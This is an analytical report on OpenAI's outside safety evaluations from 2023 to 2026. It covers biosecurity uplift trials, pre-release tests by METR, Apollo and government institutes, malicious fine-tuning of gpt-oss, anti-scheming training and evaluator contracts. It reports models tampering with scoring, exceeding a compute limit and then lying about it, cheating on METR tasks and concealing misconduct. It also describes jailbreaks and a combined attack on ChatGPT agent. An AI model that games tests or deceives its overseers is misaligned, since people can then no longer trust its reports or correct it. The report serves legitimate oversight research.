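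The partners also summarized the findings more confidently than the evidence warranted. In July 2025, Los Alamos wrote that they showed ways AI could raise novices' skills. The paper described the results only as consistent with such an effect. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published three days after the date on the paper, still described the partnership as developing tests of multimodal systems.

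### A trial with 153 participants

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

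Participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate so nobody could assemble anything dangerous from them. Participants received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no instructions for the experiments. An independent statistician assigned them to groups, and the scientists who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them. The team registered the trial's design before it began, and the statistical analysis plan before learning who was in which group.

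Only four people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent). Active Site gave these success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
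| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, however, 80 percent of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of those without, which was a significant difference. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. They got further at almost every intermediate step of the later tasks, which suggests that the models were better at getting beginners started than at helping them finish.

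The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without language models and 40 percent with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the data, the team combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a considerable help.

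The trial makes a very large average effect unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. It still establishes far more than the Los Alamos study could with ten people. Active Site's participants also had no expert to help when they got stuck.

The participants' own judgements were consistent with the modest result. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had language models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

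### How independent the trial was

The trial's funding came from the Frontier Model Forum (of which OpenAI is a member), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues reported that the funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board, which has ten listed members. The board considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

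Three OpenAI employees also helped with design and operations, along with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, worked at METR, which relies on developers for access to models.

AI companies therefore had several ways to influence the research, and the industry body had a say in whether it was published. But two of the ten board seats were not enough for a veto. A convenient change of method would have shown up against the registered plans, and the team published its code. Having several companies involved also diluted the influence of each. OpenAI could not easily have skewed the study towards its own products, because participants were free to use its competitors' models.

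The larger doubt is whether the trial tested the right people and tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks done at a computer. Novices with language models outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. These results are compatible with Active Site's, because the models had apparently made it much easier to know what to do but had helped less with carrying it out.

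*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection, that help to experts matters more and will matter sooner. An expert already has the hands-on skill that Active Site's beginners lacked, and can recognise a wrong answer. The GPT-4 study gives this some support, since the experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students', though the experts had the version without safeguards. The original Los Alamos plan would have tested experts in a laboratory, but neither the pilot nor the Active Site trial did so.

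Both experiments also used models that are now several generations old. Active Site called its trial a snapshot and wants to repeat it regularly, but eight weeks of laboratory work for 153 people is expensive. The newest model in the trial was already six months old when Active Site published the results.

### From safety tests to scientific use

OpenAI's work with the national laboratories grew quickly, mostly in areas other than biological risk. In January 2025 it agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos would share with researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* puts the number of scientists across the national laboratories at about 15,000. By August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on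 a classified network for national security research.

More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories also took part in an "AI Jam Session", where they tried advanced models on problems from their own fields. The scientists learned what the models could do, and OpenAI received structured feedback for developing later systems. The session resembled red teaming in some ways, but it focused mainly on how useful the models were.

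In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories. The memorandum provided for sharing information and left specific projects to later agreements. It supported the department's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) added specific commitments the following July:

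- $4 million in access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for about 2,000 researchers, or roughly $2,000 each
- $3 million in API support for two large scientific projects, one of them a search for better superconductors
- up to $10 million of API use for $2.5 million, a discount of 75 percent

OpenAI also promised selected laboratory researchers access to its specialised biology and cybersecurity models. None of these commitments is specifically for safety research, although laboratory leaders with early access to new models may use it to prepare evaluations. The laboratories still pay OpenAI $2.5 million after the discount, which, like free Daybreak access, may win the company long-term customers.

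Defence against disease falls somewhere between safety research and ordinary scientific use, because it could make the public safer even if nobody learns anything new about the risks of OpenAI's models. In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers free access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a collaboration with Lawrence Livermore on potential treatments for new biological threats. One of the first developers in the programme, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous requests.

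In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promised to continue supporting independent evaluations of biological risks, as well as access for trusted biosecurity organisations. It also promised to publish "high-level findings" where these would not help an attacker. The company did not attach a budget to these promises, and high-level findings may leave out details that an outside scientist would need to check them.

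Britain followed a similar model in October 2026 with the AI Biosecurity Lab. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives a total of up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government is providing £100 million and the companies up to £200 million in credits and model access. The money available for salaries and equipment therefore comes from public funds, as it did on a much smaller scale at Los Alamos.

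### Red Queen Bio

In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up that intended to use AI and laboratory experiments to find new biological risks and develop defences against them. Seetharaman (2025) reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one of its directors, Nicole Seligman, would receive shares in Red Queen Bio. Both had already invested in Helix Nano, the drug company from which Red Queen Bio had separated. Helix Nano had also helped OpenAI create tests of biological risk.

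OpenAI said that neither Altman nor Seligman took part in approving the investment. Its chief compliance officer and directors without a conflict of interest approved it. This addressed the conflict in the decision to invest. Later research still had one, because OpenAI now had a financial stake in a company that would help evaluate its models.

A month later, the two companies published *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), a laboratory study in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of copying DNA. Scientists carried out the proposals and gave GPT-5 the results, which it used to suggest further changes. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA. Miles Wang, one of the two OpenAI employees who had advised Los Alamos, called the gain "really exciting" in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates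 ability to do novel lab work* (2025).

Most of the improvement came from a simple change in how scientists handled the cells, which alone produced a 36-fold gain. The new mechanism that OpenAI emphasised produced a 2.6-fold gain. The researchers confirmed the main results in three independent experiments, but many other promising changes looked weaker when retested. OpenAI acknowledged that the improvements were specific to its set-up. The study shows that GPT-5 can contribute useful ideas, but it does not measure uplift because no comparison group of biologists tried to improve the method without the model.

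Red Queen Bio also helped build a robot that could carry out written instructions for the experiment. The robot reproduced most of the relative improvement but produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. OpenAI later worked with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on a more automated laboratory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, people still had to handle materials and oversee changes to the method. If such systems improve, the manual skill that most of Active Site's beginners lacked may become less of a barrier. OpenAI had already warned in January 2024 that wider access to laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could change the risk.

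OpenAI presented the Red Queen Bio study both as evidence that AI can speed up science and as information for its biosecurity assessments. Both companies benefited from a striking result, which OpenAI could use to interest scientists in its models and Red Queen Bio could cite as a reason to buy better defences. OpenAI had been open about its general commercial hopes. In June 2025 it wrote that biosecurity would become an attractive field for investors and that OpenAI would help speed this up.

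These interests are a good reason for another laboratory to repeat the measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong. In its account of the study, OpenAI called Red Queen Bio "a biosecurity start-up" and did not mention the investment. At Los Alamos, OpenAI had supplied only model access and advice, and Romero-Severson and colleagues disclosed the model access in their statement on funding and conflicts of interest.

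## Outside evaluation before release, 2023 to mid-2026

The biological trials took months, and newer models had appeared by the time the results were available. Evaluators who test a model before release, by contrast, get a few weeks at most, and OpenAI may still be changing the model while they test it.

METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, was the first group to attempt an outside evaluation before release. It examined GPT-4 before the launch in March 2023 and published its account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), three days after the launch. It tested for what *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and cope with unfamiliar obstacles.

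The GPT-4 system card reports that the early versions tested by the Alignment Research Center were ineffective at autonomous replication. The testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the version OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts, which removed one of the limits on the earlier ones. There is no sign that the finding affected the launch.

### GPT-4o and o1

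OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research to test GPT-4o only after releasing the text version in May 2024. METR gave the model 77 tasks in fields such as software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compared its performance with that of people working under different time limits. Apollo tested whether GPT-4o could reason about itself and about what others believed, two abilities a model would need to deceive people strategically. The model answered questions about other people's beliefs well but struggled when it had to act on such reasoning. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

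Both results appeared in the system card that August. They came too late to influence the text release, and they were reassuring and gave OpenAI no reason to hold back the voice features it was still introducing.

METR's reports gradually came out closer to the launch date. METR dates its report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, September 12, 2024, the day the model was released. Its report on the full o1 followed in January 2025, about eight weeks after that model came out. From GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, its reports on OpenAI's models are all dated the day of release. Publishing on release day gives readers the evidence sooner but ties the evaluator to OpenAI's timetable.

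Apollo tested o1 for what it calls in-context scheming. Testers give the model a goal in the prompt, strongly encourage it to pursue that goal, and watch whether it deceives people when honesty would hinder the goal. o1 scored higher on these tests than the later models o3 and o4-mini.

### Fifteen days with o3

OpenAI gave METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (a security company later renamed Irregular) early access to o3 and o4-mini, which it released in April 2025. OpenAI summarised their findings in the models' system card.

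METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints. It estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, meaning it would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. This was longer than METR had projected from past trends. METR also detected reward hacking in about 1 percent of o3's attempts. In one exercise, which asked for faster code, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

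Apollo found that both models sometimes deceived people in tasks resembling ordinary work. One model exceeded a computing limit it had been told not to change, then reported to an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. In Pattern Labs' hacking challenges, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy problems, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

None of the three assessors thought the models posed a risk of catastrophe. Pattern Labs expected o3 to give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed both models below its High threshold in every tracked field. OpenAI's summary of the three assessments mentions no resulting changes to the models. The warning that o3 could misreport its own work may have been the most useful part for users.

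### The argument over testing time

Five days before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) said the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days for testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times compared this with six months for GPT-4. A former technical employee also criticised testing checkpoints instead of the finished model.

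METR then complained too, describing its o3 evaluation as "conducted in a relatively short time" in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test...*. It had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores. METR had not meant that it had less time with o3 than with o1, according to a clarification dated April 27 in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

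OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. GPT-4's testing took six months in total, while "days" referred to the time some people had with a particular model. METR had 15 days, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous outside access to o3 lasted more than two weeks. OpenAI also disclosed that it had capped how fast evaluators could query the model, though the cap was higher than for customers.

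OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable for tests that its staff have already built, but less relevant to an evaluator who has to learn how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. A rushed evaluation will tend to underestimate what the model can do, which is worse than overestimating it when the ability is dangerous. But METR also argued that testing a model's abilities just before launch is not enough to manage risk, and more weeks with o3 would not have answered that objection.

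### More information by GPT-5, in about the same time

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access, including early checkpoints, some internal results and versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought directly. METR's evidence included reasoning traces and written assurances from OpenAI about how it had trained the model. METR concluded that modest further development was unlikely to let AI automate AI research or survive independently of people.

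SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3. On its virology troubleshooting test, GPT-5 scored 41 percent, while human experts scored 23 percent on questions matched to their specialities. The system card also reports results on a harder version of the test, in which several answers can be correct. SecureBio persuaded OpenAI to include it, which improved the published evidence but did not change the model.

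OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of commissioned red teaming by over 400 outside testers, or about 12 hours each. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections in ChatGPT's connections to other services and reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. OpenAI changed its safeguards before release to address some of them and planned further work on the rest. This testing changed the product more than the independent evaluations did, partly because OpenAI had assigned the red teamers to look for problems it could fix.

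The time available does not seem to have grown much. METR published a dated log of its next OpenAI evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received an early checkpoint on November 4 and visible reasoning the next day. It received a second checkpoint on November 7, which OpenAI confirmed as final on November 11. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, so it had about two days to collect new data for that draft and could no longer fully rely on more than a week of earlier work.

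METR asked OpenAI whether it had suppressed relevant abilities, whether training had discouraged the model from revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, and whether any known evidence contradicted METR's results. OpenAI's answers were reassuring, and METR assumed they were true without verifying them, so part of its conclusion depended on OpenAI's word. This was a sensible way to use two weeks, since nobody outside the company could have reconstructed the training process in that time.

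### Three forms of assessment

In November 2025 OpenAI described three kinds of outside assessment: independent evaluation, methodology review and expert scoring. METR's and Apollo's tests are examples of independent evaluation.

A methodology review examines OpenAI's own experiment. The reviewers read the design and the results, ask questions, and recommend changes.

In expert scoring, which OpenAI calls subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic problems and fill in surveys about how useful it was. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biologists invented their own scenarios and worked through them with helpful-only versions of the models. They rated how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included the ratings in its assessment of whether to deploy each model.

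Such ratings are quick to collect, and a specialist may notice a dangerous hint that a fixed set of questions would miss. But the specialist has to guess what a beginner would do with the advice. In Active Site's trial, beginners often failed even with models to help them, which is a reason to be cautious about such guesses.

### How reviewers changed the gpt-oss experiment

The gpt-oss review is the best documented of these exercises because both sides published what they had asked for and what happened. The experiment under review concerned gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of the model, whose weights OpenAI could not recall after release.

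*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained a model as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Using reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained it further on biology tasks with web browsing or on hacking challenges. An early draft reported a trial run on o4-mini.

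OpenAI showed the draft and unpublished details of the training data to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and held a one-hour question session. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

The most important advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model reads a laboratory procedure containing a serious error, learns how the experiment failed, and must suggest a fix. OpenAI's version has 108 questions. METR (2025) focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts. A low score on it could therefore keep OpenAI from considering a model High. If gpt-oss did badly only because its training had not prepared it for that kind of problem, OpenAI would underestimate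 what an attacker could achieve.

OpenAI therefore added to the training a set of biology procedures into which o3 had inserted errors, so that the simulated attacker practised the skill that the test measured. It checked that the model was not failing questions by refusing to answer them. It also replaced an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and added a test based on procedures that were not available online, which the model could not have memorised.

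After these changes, gpt-oss-120b still scored below the median expert's 42 percent on ProtocolQA. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the weights. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to that decision. The reviewers' changes to the experiment did not alter its outcome, but they made a mistaken "safe" result less likely.

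The outside evaluators were limited in what they could ask. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise, or what would happen if someone retrained the model with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

One disagreement remained over METR's request that OpenAI explain what results would lead it to rate a model High. OpenAI first described a holistic judgement, then told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. Setting a threshold in advance stops a company from changing it after seeing a score, but outsiders can't confirm that it stayed the same if they don't know what it was. OpenAI said it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted 8 as implemented and considered its request about thresholds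 only partly addressed.

### Government testers and the flaws they found

In August 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI also had a voluntary agreement with Britain's AISI. By the time of o3, the US institute was testing cyber and biological abilities, and AISI was testing those as well as chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards.

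The clearest case of an outside finding changing an OpenAI product came in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

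CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model and succeeded about half the time. A specialist in only conventional security or only AI might well have stopped before finding this combined attack. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. CAISI had received early access to the product but attacked the released version, so this finding did not affect the decision to launch.

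AISI's work on biological safeguards lasted longer. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of prototype safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to their findings, and the testers tried again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, its internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and it switched off the system that bans accounts.

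AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in enforcement or further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. By OpenAI's account, AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, a successful attack required advanced techniques and set off so many warnings while being developed that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before it succeeded. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, also credited the institutes' work with concrete security improvements.

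These tests changed safeguards before GPT-5 came out, which few other outside evaluations have done before a release. They had this effect because AISI worked almost as part of the engineering effort. Its testers were publicly paid and chose their own attacks, but they were testing OpenAI's safeguards against misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified severe jailbreak. However, AISI had been unable to test the final configuration properly. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. He acknowledged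 that the new safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and account bans would give further protection.

OpenAI evidently changed the safeguard in response to AISI's finding, but it did not delay the release long enough for AISI to check the change. The voluntary arrangement did not require it to wait. By August, OpenAI (2026) had announced a review of its approach to third-party testing because its models had acted outside the intended limits of evaluations by AISI and Irregular.

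### Training models not to act covertly

In a joint study, OpenAI and Apollo tried to change how models behave as well as test them. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues published the study in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, because nobody had a reliable way to observe scheming itself.

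The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. OpenAI already used it to help models refuse dangerous requests. For this study, the researchers used it to train versions of o3 and o4-mini on principles that required them to avoid covert actions and strategic deception, and to be open with people about their reasoning and intentions.

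They then tested the models on situations very different from those in training, using 26 evaluations made up of more than 180 separate environments. This matters because a model could learn to behave well on familiar examples without adopting the general rule.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

In 1,000 such tests, o3 would take about 130 covert actions before the training and 4 after it. The researchers had designed the tests to bring out covert behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The improvement also held for models that had misaligned goals before the training. Further red teaming still found misbehaviour.

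The main caveat is that the rates may have fallen partly because the models thought they were being watched. Their chains of thought often showed that they suspected a test of their alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that this suspicion made covert actions less frequent and that its absence made them more frequent, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

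The study also depended on reasoning that people could read. If future models reason less in plain English, researchers will find it harder to apply this kind of training and to check its effects. Schoen and colleagues added that they had not addressed the case that worries many alignment researchers most, deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals to get through training.

This is nevertheless the strongest example of joint research between OpenAI and an outside evaluator. Apollo had years of experience in designing tests for deception, but it could not have applied OpenAI's training methods to OpenAI's reasoning models on its own. OpenAI could have run the training alone, but it would have been evaluating its own fix. Together they reported a large improvement and evidence that part of it might not be real, and both results are useful to other developers. The study came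 too late to affect the release of o3 and o4-mini, which had been on sale for five months, but it produced a possible safeguard for later models and a better idea of how to test one.

### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

In February and March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

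That project improved METR's access to OpenAI's next model. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, instructions for setting up its own coding software, and updated answers to the questionnaire from the earlier project. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR had far more access and information than it had for o3, but it still did not obtain a measurement it trusted.

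The trouble lay in how it calculates a time horizon. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take skilled people, and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, σ is the logistic function and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50 percent. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its estimated horizon depends heavily on the few long ones.

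GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods the instructions ruled out. Suppose the model honestly completes two of ten very long tasks, cheats on four and fails the other four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20 percent and its horizon must be shorter than those tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60 percent and the horizon must be longer. If METR discards the four attempts that involved cheating, it has only six tasks left to base its estimate on.

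With the real data, the choice changed the answer enormously:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success would have raised its estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

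Neither extreme is clearly right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown whether it can do the task, and finding a hidden fault in a test may itself take considerable skill. METR also noted that the wording of its instructions could affect how often models cheat. Because the weakness was in the test, more access to the model would not have fixed it, though more time might have allowed METR to repair the faulty tasks and write new long ones.

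Even so, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Its own measurement had failed at the point where an independent result would have been most valuable, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR did not report that its work had changed the model or its release.

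METR drew some comfort from the bad behaviour because the model had cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed this and told METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. That is plausible, but catching clumsy deception is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch skilful deception. METR acknowledged that if a future model misbehaved much less, it might have become safer or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR had also seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was undergoing. METR thought that telling whether a model was safer or just better at avoiding detection would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release does not provide.

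## Payment, confidentiality and publication in evaluators' contracts

METR disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". It had worked under what it called a standard NDA. In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release.

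The excerpts use two wordings, probably from different contracts. In one, the outside party is a "Supplier" performing services for OpenAI, while in the other it is a "Researcher" with more freedom to publish.

### What evaluators agree to

A Supplier may use its own work for research, academic publication, science and education, but not commercially. Depending on the contract, either the Supplier keeps this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns the work.

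Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, the Supplier's own work product, and almost anything the Supplier learns about OpenAI's business and technology. The Supplier must keep this information secret and use it only to perform services for OpenAI, apart from the research uses above. Exceptions cover information that becomes public through no fault of the Supplier, that the Supplier can show it already had, or that it receives from someone entitled to share it.

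The definition also covers OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the Supplier discovers by using them. OpenAI has understandable reasons to protect outputs, since they reveal how capable the next product will be, a competitor could train a model on them, and a successful jailbreak could help attackers before OpenAI has a fix. But the definition also covers evidence that a model is dangerous, because that evidence consists largely of the model's outputs.

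Whether a model counts as released depends on the date the Supplier proposes to publish, so a launch can end the confidentiality of some results. However, the definition of unreleased models includes "versions and snapshots", so results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model remain confidential after the launch if OpenAI never releases that version.

A Supplier needs OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure. The excerpts include no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no list of grounds on which it may refuse.

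Under the Researcher wording, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may include information in noncommercial research publications if OpenAI has approved it in writing or if it comes from a version available to the general public. They may disclose what a law or court order requires, after trying to limit the disclosure and letting OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Neither wording has an exception for an evaluator who voluntarily warns a regulator, though the full contracts may contain one.

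### An unfavourable finding

Suppose that in January 2027 an evaluator tests a checkpoint of an unreleased model and finds that it deleted records of its own mistakes in 30 of 100 trials. OpenAI releases a later version in March. The evaluator repeats the test on it in April and counts 12 deletions in 100 trials. The table applies the two wordings to this invented case.

| Date and situation | What a Supplier could publish | What a Researcher could publish |
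|---|---|---|
| January 2027: OpenAI has approved nothing | Nothing about the finding | Nothing about the finding |
| February: OpenAI approves a summary without the figures | The approved summary | The approved summary |
| March: OpenAI releases the later version | Still only the summary | Still only the summary |
| April: the evaluator tests the released version | Nothing more without approval, if the test is part of the contracted work | The 12 deletions in 100 trials, in a noncommercial research publication |
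| January 2029: two years have passed | No change | The 30 deletions in 100 trials as well, unless they reveal a trade secret |

In January the evaluator can report the deletions only to OpenAI. It can publish the test itself if it wrote the test before the contract. It cannot fully explain its silence, because the contract's terms are also confidential, except for the passages OpenAI has made public.

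The March launch does not let a Researcher publish the January result without approval, because the checkpoint is still an unreleased snapshot. The Researcher could publish the April result, which would help anyone deciding whether to trust the model. But comparing the two results may matter more, since it would show that OpenAI had known about the deletions and released a model that still made them. The Researcher would need approval to publish that comparison before 2029.

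A Supplier has less freedom in April because its work product is confidential whichever model it concerns. It could repeat the test outside the contract through an ordinary customer account, but OpenAI could still argue that the Supplier had used the January result to decide where to look, and that it had promised not to use confidential information this way. An organisation that had never signed would not face this argument. METR, for example, has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, although it lists all its evaluations of OpenAI models as partnerships.

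METR published evaluations of at least nine OpenAI models in less than two years, between August 2024 and June 2026. By 2029, the January result would probably concern a model that few people still used.

### Secrecy in exchange for access

OpenAI's main argument for confidentiality is that it makes deeper access possible. By default, the company gives evaluators models it intends to release, and provides helpful-only models or unpublished information when a test requires them. It would be unlikely to share such material with people who could publish it immediately. METR accepts part of this argument. It values receiving technical details in confidence and thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property.

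Review can also correct mistakes. OpenAI knew of a possible bug in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR might never have found on its own. OpenAI cites METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on o1 as examples of work published after review.

These are good reasons to let OpenAI see a draft and remove genuine secrets, but weaker reasons to let it approve the whole text. If OpenAI thought a report was inaccurate, it could tell the evaluator before publication and publish a reply afterwards. A right of approval also lets it block an accurate report that contains no genuine secrets but has an embarrassing result.

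Technology can provide some of the confidentiality that evaluators now promise by contract. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an August 2026 trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave. The enclave hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no safety score.

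### Approval in practice

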